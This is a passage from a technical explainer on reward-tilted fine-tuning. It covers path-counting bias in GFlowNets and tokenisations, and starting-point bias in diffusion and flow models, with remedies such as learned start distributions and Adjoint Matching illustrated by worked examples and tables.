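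- In the first, the model assigned one of five values to each of six variables, in any order. Both pairs performed similarly, as the theory predicts, and trajectory balance and path consistency learning did best overall.
- In the second, the model built networks of cause and effect among five variables by adding one arrow at a time. The matching methods again performed similarly, while soft actor-critic was significantly worse on average, mainly because its training was unstable.
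- In the third, the model built evolutionary trees from six biological datasets. The measure was the correlation between a tree's reward and the logarithm of its probability. On the first dataset, it was 0.78 for trajectory balance and 0.74 for path consistency learning, 0.91 for detailed balance and 0.87 for soft Q-learning, and 0.60 for soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic did best on one of the six datasets.

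These experiments support the equivalences but do not measure the path-counting bias, since all the reinforcement learning methods used the corrected reward. The first task would have had no bias anyway, because every assignment has 720 paths. In the second, a network with five arrows has 120 possible orders and one with three arrows has 6, so an uncorrected bonus would have favoured the larger network by a factor of 20.

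### When the program doesn't recognise identical outputs

The correction works only if the program identifies which paths lead to the same output. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) studies a case where it often does not. Programs that build graphs (networks of nodes and edges) usually number the nodes, and two graphs can be identical except for the numbering. Checking for this at every step takes a lot of computation, and a GFlowNet that skips the check treats identical graphs as different.

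In one experiment, the model connected six nodes and received the same reward for every connected graph. Ignoring how the nodes are numbered, there are 112 such graphs, and each should have been equally likely. Without a correction, a graph's probability was proportional to the number of distinct ways to number its nodes. A chain of six nodes has 360 numberings, while the graph that connects every pair has only one. The total flow should have been 112, but the trained model's estimate was 26,706, almost exactly the number of connected graphs with numbered nodes (26,704). Rescaling the reward according to each graph's symmetry restored equal probabilities and the correct total.

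In another experiment, models were trained to build molecules from ready-made fragments. Here the bias was reversed and favored symmetric fragments, because these offer more equivalent places to attach the next piece. In 5,000 molecules, the uncorrected model used cyclohexane, a six-carbon ring, 5,220 times, compared with 1,042 times after the correction. The correction had a much smaller effect on quality, raising the average reward of the best molecules from 0.941 to 0.952.

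### Tokens and text

Ordinary language generation avoids the problem because each token sequence has exactly one path, which adds its tokens from left to right. The backward probabilities are all 1, so no correction is needed.

The problem returns if "output" means something that several token sequences share. Many reasoning traces can lead to one answer, and several token sequences can spell the same text, since a word might be a single token or two shorter ones. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of possible tokenisations generally grows exponentially with the length of the text. The usual encoder always picks the same one, called the canonical tokenisation, but a model can generate the others.

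The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenisations. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum exactly is #P-hard, which makes an efficient general method unlikely. Its experiments suggest that the canonical tokenisation holds most of the probability. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) finds the same and reports that almost canonical tokenisations hold much of the remainder.

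A KL penalty handles multiple tokenisations correctly without summing their probabilities. Suppose two texts have equal rewards and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The first has only one tokenisation. The second has a canonical tokenisation with probability 49% and nine others that share the remaining 1%. With a KL penalty on tokens, both texts stay at 50%. With an entropy bonus alone, all eleven sequences become equally likely, so the second text's probability rises to 10/11, or about 91%.

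A developer can also combine the two. If the KL coefficient is β and the entropy coefficient is η, the optimal probability of a token sequence is proportional to

P(τ)^{β/(β+η)} exp(r/(β+η)).

The exponent on P is below 1, which makes rare sequences more likely relative to common ones. When the KL and entropy coefficients are equal in the example, the second text has a probability of about 59%, and its nine unusual tokenisations grow from 1% to about 18% of all samples. A smaller entropy coefficient weakens this effect, but a KL penalty does not entirely remove the path-counting bias while an entropy bonus remains.

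One way to restore a single path per text is to allow only canonical sequences. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) does this by conditioning the model on producing a canonical sequence, though it notes that conditioning can greatly change the probabilities of individual next tokens.

Different tokenisations can also cause errors in training software. When a model works as an agent over several calls, the software may store its replies as text and convert them back into tokens later. NVIDIA's documentation page *On-Policy Corrections* describes a case in which the model generates "_Skinny" as two tokens and the software later encodes it as one. The training step then computes probabilities for a path the model did not take, even though the text is identical, and any KL estimate based on those probabilities has the same error. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes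 fixing this by returning the original token IDs along with the text.

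## What changes when the starting point is fixed?

If the fine-tuned model has to keep the reference model's distribution over starting points, a trajectory penalty generally doesn't produce the reward tilt. The model can still improve what happens after each start, but it can't choose promising starts more often. The gap between its output distribution and the tilt is the starting-point bias, which *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich et al., 2024) calls the initial value function bias.

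Image generators normally start from a fixed distribution, standard Gaussian noise. Uehara and colleagues note that typical algorithms for this kind of control problem also assume a fixed starting point. Their own method lets the start distribution change, but they had to train a second model to generate the new starting noise.

### A separate tilt for each start

Splitting the trajectory KL at the start gives

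KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_0‖P_0) + E_{x_0∼Q_0}[KL(Q(·|x_0)‖P(·|x_0))],

where Q_0 and P_0 are the two start distributions. Tang (2024), in *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control*, proves the continuous-time version and uses it to solve the problem with free starts in two steps. The first step finds the best way to continue from each start. The second chooses the start distribution, trading the value of each start against the first KL term. If Q_0 has to equal P_0, that term is zero and there is no second step.

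The first step is the original fine-tuning problem again, with P(·|x_0) as the reference. Its solution is a tilt for that start alone, and its best achievable value is β log Z(x_0). Multiplying by the unchanged probability of the start gives the fixed-start optimum, written Q_F to distinguish it from the free-start optimum Q*:

Q_F(τ) = P(τ) exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x_0).

The only difference from Q* is that Z(x_0) replaces the overall constant Z. Summing over all trajectories that end in y gives the output distribution:

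Q_F(y) = P(y) exp(r(y)/β) E_P[1/Z(X_0) | X_T = y].

Q_F's output distribution is, up to a constant, the reward tilt multiplied by the reference model's average of 1/Z(X_0) given the output. This average is small for outputs that the reference model reaches mostly from promising starting points, where Z is large. Q_F therefore produces those outputs less often than the tilt does, and it more often produces outputs that come mostly from poor starting points, where Z is small.

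The bias disappears only if every start has the same value. For Q_F to match the tilt, the conditional average of 1/Z(X_0) must equal 1/Z for every output, so the overall average must also equal 1/Z. But Z is the average of Z(X_0), so by Jensen's inequality the average of 1/Z(X_0) exceeds 1/Z unless Z(X_0) is constant.

After the start, Q_F and Q* reweight each step by h in the same way. The fixed-start model therefore has the same transition probabilities as the free-start model, but a different distribution of starting points.

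### An example with two starts

Suppose a model is equally likely to begin from a or b. From a, the reference model gives a good output 90% of the time, and from b only 10% of the time. Let exp(r/β) be 4 for a good output and 1 for a bad one. The starting values are

Z(a) = 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 and Z(b) = 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3,

and their average is Z = 2.5. Tilting each start separately raises the chance of a good output to 3.6/3.7, or 97.3%, from a, and to 0.4/1.3, or 30.8%, from b. With equally likely starts, 64% of outputs are good. The reward tilt makes 80% good, because it also begins from a 74% of the time.

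| | Reference | Free-start optimum | Fixed-start optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that begin from a | 50% | 74% | 50% |
| Good outputs from a | 90% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Good outputs from b | 10% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Good outputs overall | 50% | 80% | 64% |
| Good outputs that came from a | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| Bad outputs that came from a | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Output KL | 0 | 0.193 | 0.040 |
| Trajectory KL | 0 | 0.193 | 0.102 |

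At the free-start optimum, the trajectory KL and the output KL are equal because the model keeps the reference model's distribution of starts for each output. At the fixed-start optimum, the trajectory KL is 0.102 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), of which 0.040 comes from the change in outputs and 0.062 from the change in starts given outputs. More than half of the penalty is therefore for a change that cannot be seen in the outputs.

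The model could reach 80% good outputs without changing its starts, but only with larger changes after each start. The smallest trajectory KL that achieves this is 0.424, which raises the chance of a good output to about 99.2% after a and 60.8% after b. This is more than twice the output KL of 0.193, and the objective would fall from 0.785β at the fixed-start optimum to 0.685β.

In *WTF?!*, Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point. With fixed starts, a trajectory penalty acts on the output distribution as a Schrödinger-bridge cost, which is the smallest trajectory KL of any process with the required starts and outputs. In their formulation, the reward still determines which outputs the model favours, whereas a standard Schrödinger-bridge problem prescribes both the start and output distributions.

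### Equally good outputs

The bias also changes the balance among outputs with the same reward. Suppose all the good outputs from a are landscapes and all the good outputs from b are portraits, and the reference model produces nine good landscapes for every good portrait. The reward tilt keeps this ratio, with good landscapes making up 72% of all outputs and good portraits 8%. With fixed starts, the shares are about 48.6% and 15.4%, so the ratio falls to about 3.2 to 1.

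A smaller β doesn't remove the bias. As β approaches zero, the fixed-start model comes to produce equal numbers of landscapes and portraits, because each start leads only to its own kind of good output, while the reward tilt still produces nine landscapes for every portrait. A developer who looked only at the average reward would miss this difference, because the share of good outputs approaches 100% for both optima.

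At the other extreme, β is large and the model changes only a little. To first order, the reward tilt then raises the average reward by Var(r)/β, where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the reference model. With fixed starts, the increase is the average of Var(r|X_0)/β, so the model gains only from the variation in reward that remains once the start is known. In the example, fixing the starts leaves 0.09/0.25, or 36%, of the full gain. For the β used in the table, the share of good outputs rises by 14 percentage points instead of 30, which is about 47% of the full gain.

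There is also a limit on how large the bias can be. Fixing the starts lowers the best achievable objective from β log Z to β E_P[log Z(X_0)], and the loss equals

β KL(P_0‖Q*_0),

where Q*_0 is the start distribution that the free-start optimum would choose. Since Q_F and Q* take the same steps, the KL between their outputs can't exceed the KL between their starts. In the example, the KL of the fixed-start outputs from the reward tilt is 0.069, and the limit is 0.131. A developer could estimate this limit before training by generating several outputs from each of many starts with the reference model. When β is small, though, a few very good outputs can dominate each average, so the estimate needs many samples.

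### From no bias to no effect

If the start and the output are independent under the reference model, every start has the same distribution of outputs and hence the same value Z. The fixed-start optimum then gives exactly the reward tilt for any reward. *Adjoint Matching* removes the bias this way, by adding enough noise during generation to make the process memoryless. *Efficient Generative Modeling beyond Memoryless Diffusion via Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2026) points out that the start and the output also remain independent at the optimum. This is a limitation because the process can't learn to pair particular starts with particular outputs.

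At the opposite extreme, the start completely determines the output. Write g(x_0) for the output reached from x_0. Then

Z(x_0) = exp(r(g(x_0))/β),

which cancels the reward factor in the formula for Q_F, leaving the reference model unchanged. Any other output from the same start has probability zero under the reference, so producing it would incur an infinite penalty. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues observe that fine-tuning a noiseless sampler in this way would have no effect. This matters in practice because flow models and DDIM, a common way of sampling from diffusion models, usually run without added noise.

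Such a generator can still produce the reward-tilted output distribution if its starting distribution can change. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) tilts the noise distribution by the reward of the output that each noise value produces. The tilted noise distribution has the same normalizing constant Z as the tilted output distribution, and passing the tilted noise through the unchanged generator gives the tilted outputs.

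Most noisy processes fall between these extremes. In the two-start example, let the chance of a good output be p from a and 1 − p from b, with everything else as before. The reference model always makes 50% of outputs good, and the reward tilt always makes 80% good, but the fixed-start result depends on p:

| Chance of a good output from a | Good outputs at the fixed-start optimum |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
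| 70% | 77% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 99% | 52% |
| 100% | 50% |

### Gaussian outputs with a linear reward

The size of the bias has an exact formula when the start x_0 and the output y are jointly Gaussian. Let x_0 have mean 0 and variance 1, and y have mean m, variance 1 and correlation ρ with x_0. Given x_0, the output has mean m + ρx_0 and variance 1 − ρ². Suppose the reward rises linearly with the output, so that r(y)/β = λy.

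Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(λy) moves its mean by λ times its variance and leaves the variance alone. The reward tilt therefore moves the mean output by λ. With fixed starts, each start has its own Gaussian, whose variance is only 1 − ρ². The mean output from every start, and so the overall mean, moves by

λ(1 − ρ²).

The missing shift of λρ² would have come from changing the starts. From the formula for a Gaussian average,

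log Z(x_0) = λ(m + ρx_0) + λ²(1 − ρ²)/2.

Since this rises with x_0 at a rate of λρ, the free-start optimum would move the mean start by λρ. The output moves by ρ for each unit the start moves, so the shift in the start would move the output by λρ². Adding this to λ(1 − ρ²) gives the full shift of λ.

At the fixed-start optimum, the trajectory KL is λ²(1 − ρ²)/2 and the output KL is λ²(1 − ρ²)²/2, so the output KL is 1 − ρ² times the trajectory KL. If ρ² is 0.9, the mean moves by a tenth of the intended amount, and nine tenths of the trajectory KL comes from the change in the distribution of starts given outputs.

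With a linear reward, a developer who knew ρ could correct the output distribution by replacing β with the smaller coefficient β(1 − ρ²), because the bias affects only the mean.

### Quadratic rewards

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, calculate the bias for a reward that falls with the squared distance from a target. In one dimension, let r(y) = −(y − a)² and write κ for 1/β. The calculation again begins with the outputs from one start. Tilting them pulls their mean toward a and reduces their variance from 1 − ρ² to

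(1 − ρ²) / [1 + 2κ(1 − ρ²)].

Averaging the means over all starts shows that the overall mean covers the following fraction of the distance from m to a:

2κ(1 − ρ²) / [1 + 2κ(1 − ρ²)].

For the reward tilt, the fraction is 2κ/(1 + 2κ), which is larger whenever ρ is not zero. The overall variance is the variance of the outputs from each start plus the variance of the mean outputs between starts:

[1 + 2κ(1 − ρ²)²] / [1 + 2κ(1 − ρ²)]².

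The tilt has a smaller variance, 1/(1 + 2κ). The fixed-start model therefore moves too little toward the target and leaves its outputs too spread out. The table shows the results for κ = 1, along with the shift for a linear reward.

| Squared correlation ρ² | Linear reward: share of the tilt's shift | Quadratic reward: share of the distance to a | Quadratic reward: output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
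| 0 (the reward tilt) | 100% | 67% | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 17% | 0.708 |
| 1 (no effect) | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Here a smaller β can't correct both errors. If ρ² is 0.5, raising κ from 1 to 2 moves the mean the intended 67% of the distance, but reduces the variance to 0.222 instead of the intended 0.333.

Dandapanthula and Boffi prove the result in any number of dimensions. These formulas then apply along each principal direction of the output distribution, adjusted for its variance. They conclude that, in this setting, no noise schedule can produce the reward tilt unless it makes the start and output independent. They attribute the formula to a deterministic guided process, but in the proof they derive the output distribution of the optimally controlled noisy process, which is the relevant process here.

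The proof also shows how noise reduces the correlation. At each moment, one divides the variance of the added noise by the variance of the partly formed output, adds up these ratios over the whole process, and calls the total A. The squared correlation is then exp(−A). For a flow model that moves linearly between noise and data, both with variance 1, a constant noise level η gives

ρ² = exp(−πη²/2).

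At η = 1, ρ² is about 0.21, so a linear reward moves the mean by 79% of the intended amount. At η = 0.5, the shift falls to 32% of the intended amount. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues saw the same kind of error when they fine-tuned a one-dimensional flow model with constant noise and got biased output distributions.

A second error can partly offset this bias. Dandapanthula and Boffi study guidance, which steers a frozen model during generation instead of retraining it. Practical methods often estimate h from only a few possible outputs, sometimes just one. In the Gaussian case with a memoryless process, estimating h from one output can push the mean too far toward the target and makes the variance too small. The starting-point bias acts in the opposite direction.

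### What the fixed-start optimum preserves

The factor exp(r(y)/β)/Z(x_0) depends on the trajectory only through its start and output, so the bridge given both endpoints is the same as the reference model's. The start distribution is also the same, by assumption.

The distribution of starts given an output does change, because

Q_F(x_0|y) is proportional to P(x_0|y) / Z(x_0).

Among trajectories that end in a given output, a smaller share begin from promising starts than in the reference model. In the two-start example, the share of good outputs that came from start a falls from 90% to 76%. In the Gaussian example with a linear reward, the average start among trajectories that end in a given output falls by λρ(1 − ρ²) if λ and ρ are positive.

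| Feature of the reference model | Free-start optimum | Fixed-start optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Start distribution | Changes if starts differ in value | Preserved |
| Relative frequency of outputs with equal rewards | Preserved | Can change |
| Starts given an output | Preserved | Changes if they differ in value |
| Path given both start and output | Preserved | Preserved |
| Whole path given only the output | Preserved | Changes if its possible starts differ in value |

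Whether the changes in the last column are a problem depends on what the start represents. Random noise has no meaning, so a developer may be happy to change it. In image translation, however, the start is the picture that the model has to transform. *Tilted Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (Kholkin, Burnaev and Korotin, 2026) therefore keeps the distribution of source images and requires the outputs to follow the reward-tilted distribution, instead of letting the trajectory penalty determine the output distribution. A prompt is also a meaningful start, and the developer usually wants a separate tilt for each prompt.

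The starting-point bias also affects methods that train on finished images by adding noise to them in the usual way. When a fixed-start optimum has this bias, adding noise gives too much weight to promising starts, so it no longer reproduces the fine-tuned model's own paths.

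## How can diffusion and flow models remove the starting-point bias?

Fine-tuning can remove the starting-point bias in diffusion and flow models either by changing the distribution of the starting noise along with the later generation steps, or by using a noisier generation process in which the starting noise has no influence on the output. Both methods need noise to be added during generation, because the trajectory KL does not work as a penalty without it.

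### What it costs to steer a noisy process

A sampler that adds noise as it goes follows a stochastic differential equation,

dX = b(X, t) dt + σ(t) dB.

Time runs from 0 at the starting noise to 1 at the finished image, so here T = 1. Over a short time h, the state moves by bh and then receives Gaussian noise with variance σ²h. Fine-tuning adds a control u, a push that can depend on the current state and time:

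dX = [b(X, t) + σ(t) u(X, t)] dt + σ(t) dB.

The control moves the mean of each short step by σuh and leaves the variance alone. The KL for the step is the squared change in the mean divided by twice the variance:

(σ‖u‖h)² / (2σ²h) = ½‖u‖²h.

Adding up the steps and averaging over the fine-tuned model's runs gives

KL(Q(·|x_0)‖P(·|x_0)) = E_Q[∫ ½‖u(X_t, t)‖² dt | X_0 = x_0].

Girsanov's theorem makes this argument rigorous in continuous time. A developer can therefore estimate the penalty by adding up the squared control along sampled trajectories, without computing the probability of any image.

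The same change in drift adds more to the trajectory KL when there is less noise. If w = σu is the change in drift, it adds ‖w‖²/(2σ²) per unit of time. Suppose fine-tuning adds 1 to the drift of a one-dimensional process throughout one unit of time. The trajectory KL is 0.5 if σ is 1, 50 if σ is 0.1, and 5,000 if σ is 0.01. Without noise, it is infinite for any change in drift, so it doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones. The output KL can still distinguish them. If a noiseless model's outputs follow a standard Gaussian and fine-tuning shifts each of them by 1, the output KL is 0.5.

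### Learning the starting noise

If the start distribution Q_0 can change as well, the chain rule adds its KL to the cost of the control. The objective becomes

J(Q) = E_Q[r(X_1)] − β E_Q[∫ ½‖u‖² dt] − β KL(Q_0‖P_0).

The best control from a given start x_0 achieves an objective value of β log Z(x_0). Choosing the start distribution Q_0 is therefore the original fine-tuning problem with β log Z(x_0) as the reward. The solution is the tilted start distribution found earlier, P(x_0)Z(x_0)/Z.

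Tang proves this with the full coefficient β on the start term. The first version of Uehara and colleagues' paper prints half that coefficient, and an optimiser using it would weight the starts by Z(x_0)² instead of Z(x_0). In the earlier example with two equally likely starts, where Z(a) = 3.7 and Z(b) = 1.3, the model would start from a in 89% of samples instead of 74%, and 90% of its outputs would be good instead of the intended 80%.

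ELEGANT, the method from Uehara and colleagues, first estimates the starting values by running the reference model from many starts and recording the rewards. Fitting a network to exp(r/β) is numerically unstable when β is small, so they recommend fitting the average reward from each start instead. This is exact only if the spread of rewards around the average is the same for every start. Otherwise it undervalues starts with more variable rewards, because two starts with the same average reward get the same weight even if one of them occasionally leads to a much better image.

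ELEGANT then trains a second diffusion process that runs before the main one and generates the new starting noise. The second process always begins from the same point, so there is only one starting value and no bias. Tang describes a more general version in which the second process begins from a distribution, but the stated result holds only if that distribution is a single point; otherwise the bias comes back. Finally, ELEGANT trains the control for the main process, using the learned starts.

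The developer therefore has to train a value estimate and two generators, and errors in any of them affect the outputs. Tang bounds the total variation distance between the outputs and the reward tilt (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs). The bound is the sum of a term for the start distribution and a term for the control,

(η/2) √(∫ 1/σ(t)² dt),

where η is the largest root-mean-square error in the added drift at any time. With constant noise, reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 makes the second term ten times larger. Uehara and colleagues say that their method is unsuitable for flow models that run without noise.

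One test of ELEGANT used a task with a known true reward, which was how strongly a short DNA sequence binds to a human protein. Training used a learned estimate of that reward. A version without the KL penalty reached 1.0 on the learned reward but only 0.76 on the true one, while ELEGANT reached 0.989 and 0.88. PPO with a KL penalty reached 0.987 and 0.84. These results support using a penalty, but they don't isolate the benefit of learning the starting distribution, because the version without the penalty also kept the original starting noise.

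### Making the process forget its start

The second remedy relies on the fact that one trained network can drive many different samplers. A linear flow model learns from mixtures

X_t = tY + (1 − t)ε,

where Y is a training image and ε is Gaussian noise. The network learns v(x, t), the average velocity of the mixtures that pass through x at time t. Following v without noise turns a random start into an image. One can also add noise of any strength, as long as the drift compensates for it:

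dX = [v + (σ²/2) ∇ log p_t] dt + σ dB.

Here p_t is the density of X_t. The gradient of its logarithm, called the score, points toward more probable states, so the extra term counteracts the spreading caused by the noise. The score can be computed from v with a simple formula, so the sampler needs no second network. If v is exact, all these samplers have the same distribution at every time, including at the output, but they differ in how much the output depends on the starting point.

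Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove that dependence by choosing

σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t,

which turns the drift into 2v − x/t. The table shows this schedule along with the squared correlation between X_t and the output, for one-dimensional Gaussian data with variance 1.

| Time t | σ² | Squared correlation of X_t with the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.012 |
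| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Near the start, the noise keeps replacing the current value with a fresh one, while the term −x/t keeps the values from spreading out. In the Gaussian case, the squared correlation between start and output is exp(−A), where A is the integral over time of σ² divided by the variance of the state. This ratio is about 2/t near the start, so its integral over any interval that begins at 0 is infinite, and the state is independent of the starting point at every t > 0.

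Another explanation is that the memoryless process is the exact time reversal of one that gradually adds noise to finished images. X_t therefore relates to the output just as the training mixture tY + (1 − t)ε relates to Y, and at time 0 that mixture contains nothing of the image. By the same reasoning, the original diffusion sampler, DDPM, is memoryless in the limit of small steps, while DDIM without noise is not.

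With this schedule, ordinary fine-tuning from a fixed start distribution produces the reward tilt without training a second model. Image translation needs a different correction because its output should depend on the starting point.

### Why any sampler works afterwards

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues characterize exactly which noise schedules make the start and the output independent (Proposition 1). For the linear flow, the noise only has to be strong enough near the start. Half as much noise, with σ² = (1 − t)/t, would also work, but no constant noise level would.

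If the fine-tuned model has to work with any sampler, training must use the memoryless schedule σ² = 2(1 − t)/t, by their Theorem 1. This matters because developers usually want to generate images without adding noise during sampling, which takes fewer steps for good results. A developer who always samples with the training schedule could use another memoryless schedule.

The reason is that the optimal control adds σ²∇ log h to the drift, where h is the reference model's average of exp(r/β) over the outputs it would reach from the current state. With this schedule, the new drift is

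2v − x/t + [2(1 − t)/t] ∇ log h = 2v* − x/t, with v* = v + [(1 − t)/t] ∇ log h.

The new drift has the same form as the old one, with v* in place of v. v* is the velocity that a flow model would have learned from images drawn from the reward tilt, so using it in any sampler, including the noiseless one, gives the same output distribution. With half the noise, the added term has the wrong size, and the formulas for converting between samplers no longer hold.

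A Gaussian example shows the conversion at work. Let the reference outputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and let r(y)/β = λy, so that the reward tilt moves the mean by λ. The optimal change in velocity is

v* − v = λ(1 − t) / [t² + (1 − t)²].

Following v* without noise takes a starting point x_0 to the output x_0 + λ, while the reference model takes it to x_0. The whole output distribution moves by λ, as intended.

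The conversion preserves the output distribution but not the trajectories to which training applied the penalty. In this example, the output KL between the two noiseless models is λ²/2, while their trajectory KL is infinite. If a developer trains with memoryless noise and then generates without noise, the penalty still limits how far the distribution of images, and of partly formed images at each time, moves from the reference model's, but it doesn't limit changes in which image a given starting point produces.

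### How Adjoint Matching finds the control

The formula for v* contains h, which is too expensive to compute for real images. One could train the control by differentiating the objective through the entire generation process, but this is often unstable. Other methods reweight sampled trajectories to imitate the optimal process, but the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the dimension. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead turn the problem into a regression, which they call Adjoint Matching. Each round has four steps:

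1. Generate trajectories with the current model and the memoryless noise.
2. At each finished image, compute the gradient of r/β, which shows how to change the image to raise its reward.
3. Carry this gradient back along the trajectory, using the drift of the frozen reference model. The result, g_t, estimates how a small nudge at time t would affect the final reward.
4. Train the network to bring its change in velocity, v_new − v, closer to [(1 − t)/t] g_t at every step.

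The regression averages g_t over the trajectories passing through the same state. At the optimum, this average equals ∇ log h, so the target matches the formula for v*. In the Gaussian example, g_t is λt/[t² + (1 − t)²] on every trajectory, and the regression target is exactly right from the first round.

An ordinary gradient would also include how the control reacts to the nudge. The terms for this reaction average to zero at the optimum, so Adjoint Matching leaves them out, which saves computation and can reduce the noise in training. It calls the simplified gradient the "lean adjoint" and proves that the optimal control is the only critical point of the expected loss. The proof assumes the control can be any function, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will find the optimum.

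The method also needs a reward with an informative gradient. With a yes-or-no check, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the regression leaves the model unchanged. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove a similar result for guidance. In their example, the reference model is equally likely to produce positive and negative numbers, and the reward is lower by a fixed amount for the negative ones. The reward tilt would strongly favour the positive numbers, but guidance that uses the gradients of a few sampled rewards leaves the split at 50:50, however large the difference in reward, even with memoryless noise.

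### Results on images

Constant noise gave biased outputs in the one-dimensional test by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, but the memoryless schedule produced the reward tilt.

Their main experiment used a flow model that generates 512 × 512 images from text. The reward was ImageReward, a model of human preferences, multiplied by a factor that acts as 1/β. They ran each method three times, using 40,000 training prompts per run, and tested it on 1,000 others. In the table, ClipScore measures how well images match their prompts, HPS v2 is a second model of human preferences not used in training, and diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ. DRaFT-1 optimises the reward through the last generation step, with no KL penalty. The discrete adjoint method differentiates the memoryless objective directly. All results are for sampling without noise.

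| Model | ClipScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Discrete adjoint, 1/β = 12,500 | 29.3 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/β = 1,000 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/β = 2,500 | 31.6 | 24.1 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, 1/β = 12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

With the weakest penalty, Adjoint Matching scored about as well as DRaFT-1 on human preference and kept considerably more diversity. The discrete adjoint method has the same optimum as Adjoint Matching but made much smaller gains, so it was probably still far from that optimum when training stopped.

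These scores don't show whether the images follow the reward-tilted distribution. A tilt toward a narrow set of images would also reduce diversity, and nobody can compute the correct diversity for comparison. The experiments also didn't include Adjoint Matching on this model with a different noise schedule, so the image results don't separate the effect of the memoryless schedule from that of the regression loss. The support for the schedule comes from the mathematics and the one-dimensional test.

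### The trouble with very large noise

Infinite noise is impossible to simulate, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shift the schedule slightly to avoid dividing by zero. This brings back very little of the bias. In the Gaussian example, replacing t by t + 0.01 in the denominator leaves a squared correlation of about 0.0001 between the start and the output.

Simulating the process in finite steps causes a larger error. In the Gaussian example with steps of 0.01, the ordinary update at t = 0.01 gives the next state a variance of about 1.98, but the network was trained on states with a variance of about 0.96 at that time. Later steps gradually correct the excess noise.

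The image experiment shows this kind of gap. The reference model had a ClipScore of 28.3 without noise but only 24.2 with memoryless noise, although an exact simulation of a perfect model would give the same distribution of outputs either way. The penalty during fine-tuning therefore measured departures from a noticeably worse process than the one a developer would normally use. After Adjoint Matching with the weakest penalty, the gap was only about 1 point (31.7 without noise and 30.6 with it). Some of what the model learned under memoryless noise may have been how to compensate for simulation errors rather than what people prefer.

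### How noisy are the training targets?

*A Unified Perspective on Fine-Tuning and Sampling with Diffusion and Flow Models* (Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo, 2026) compares Adjoint Matching with other losses that could train a model to produce the reward tilt. Each loss trains the network to predict a random target, so the paper splits it into a bias and a variance. The bias is the squared distance between the network's prediction and the average target, and the variance is the scatter of the targets around their average. The variance doesn't change the expected gradient, but it makes the gradient from any one batch less reliable.

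They weight the errors at different times so that the bias corresponds to a trajectory KL. For the score-matching losses, this KL is the forward KL from the optimal process to the trained one.

| Loss | What the network learns to predict | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint Matching | The reward gradient carried back along the trajectory | Finite |
| Conditional score matching | The noise in a noised sample, as in ordinary diffusion training | Infinite |
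| Target score matching | The gradient of the tilt's log density at the finished sample | Infinite |
| Novel score matching | A weighted combination of the two score-matching targets | Finite |

For Adjoint Matching, the variance is at most s²/2 times the reference model's average squared reward gradient, where s² is the variance of a Gaussian no more sharply peaked than the reference distribution. The bound assumes that the reference distribution has a single peak, which isn't true of real image distributions. The researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for fine-tuning, but expect similar behaviour if trajectories spend most of their time near individual peaks.

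In practice, developers can still use the ordinary diffusion loss because they weight the errors differently, which keeps the variance finite but means the loss no longer corresponds to the trajectory KL. The score-matching losses also have the disadvantage for fine-tuning that they need samples from the reward tilt. One can substitute samples from the current model and repeat, but there is no proof that this converges to the tilt.

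The paper's experiments use only Adjoint Matching, so they don't test the ranking. They do compare sampling without noise to memoryless sampling after fine-tuning the public models Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3. For version 1.5, sampling without noise scored better on the two human preference models, while memoryless sampling matched the prompts better. For version 3, memoryless sampling did slightly better overall. Since the two samplers should produce the same images in theory, these differences come from approximation errors, and they don't consistently favour either sampler.

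### Fine-tuning without noise

Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, avoid the large early noise by training directly on the noiseless process. Tang is a co-author. The fine-tuned model follows

dX = [v(X, t) + u(X, t)] dt,

and the objective subtracts β∫½‖u‖² dt from the reward. This looks like the control cost from Girsanov's theorem, but without noise it is no longer a KL divergence. It is a direct penalty on changing the velocity, and it stays finite where the trajectory KL would be infinite. The method also allows other penalties, such as the fourth or sixth power of the size of u. The training loop resembles Adjoint Matching, with noiseless trajectories.

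The researchers state that this method does not produce the exact reward tilt. The error can be large. In the earlier Gaussian example with a quadratic reward and β = 1, the optimum with the quadratic velocity penalty moves the mean 76% of the way to the target and reduces the variance to 0.058. The reward tilt moves the mean 67% of the way and reduces the variance to 0.333. Raising β until the mean is right would still leave the variance at 0.111, a third of the intended value. The outputs are therefore much too similar to each other, whereas the starting-point bias leaves them too spread out.

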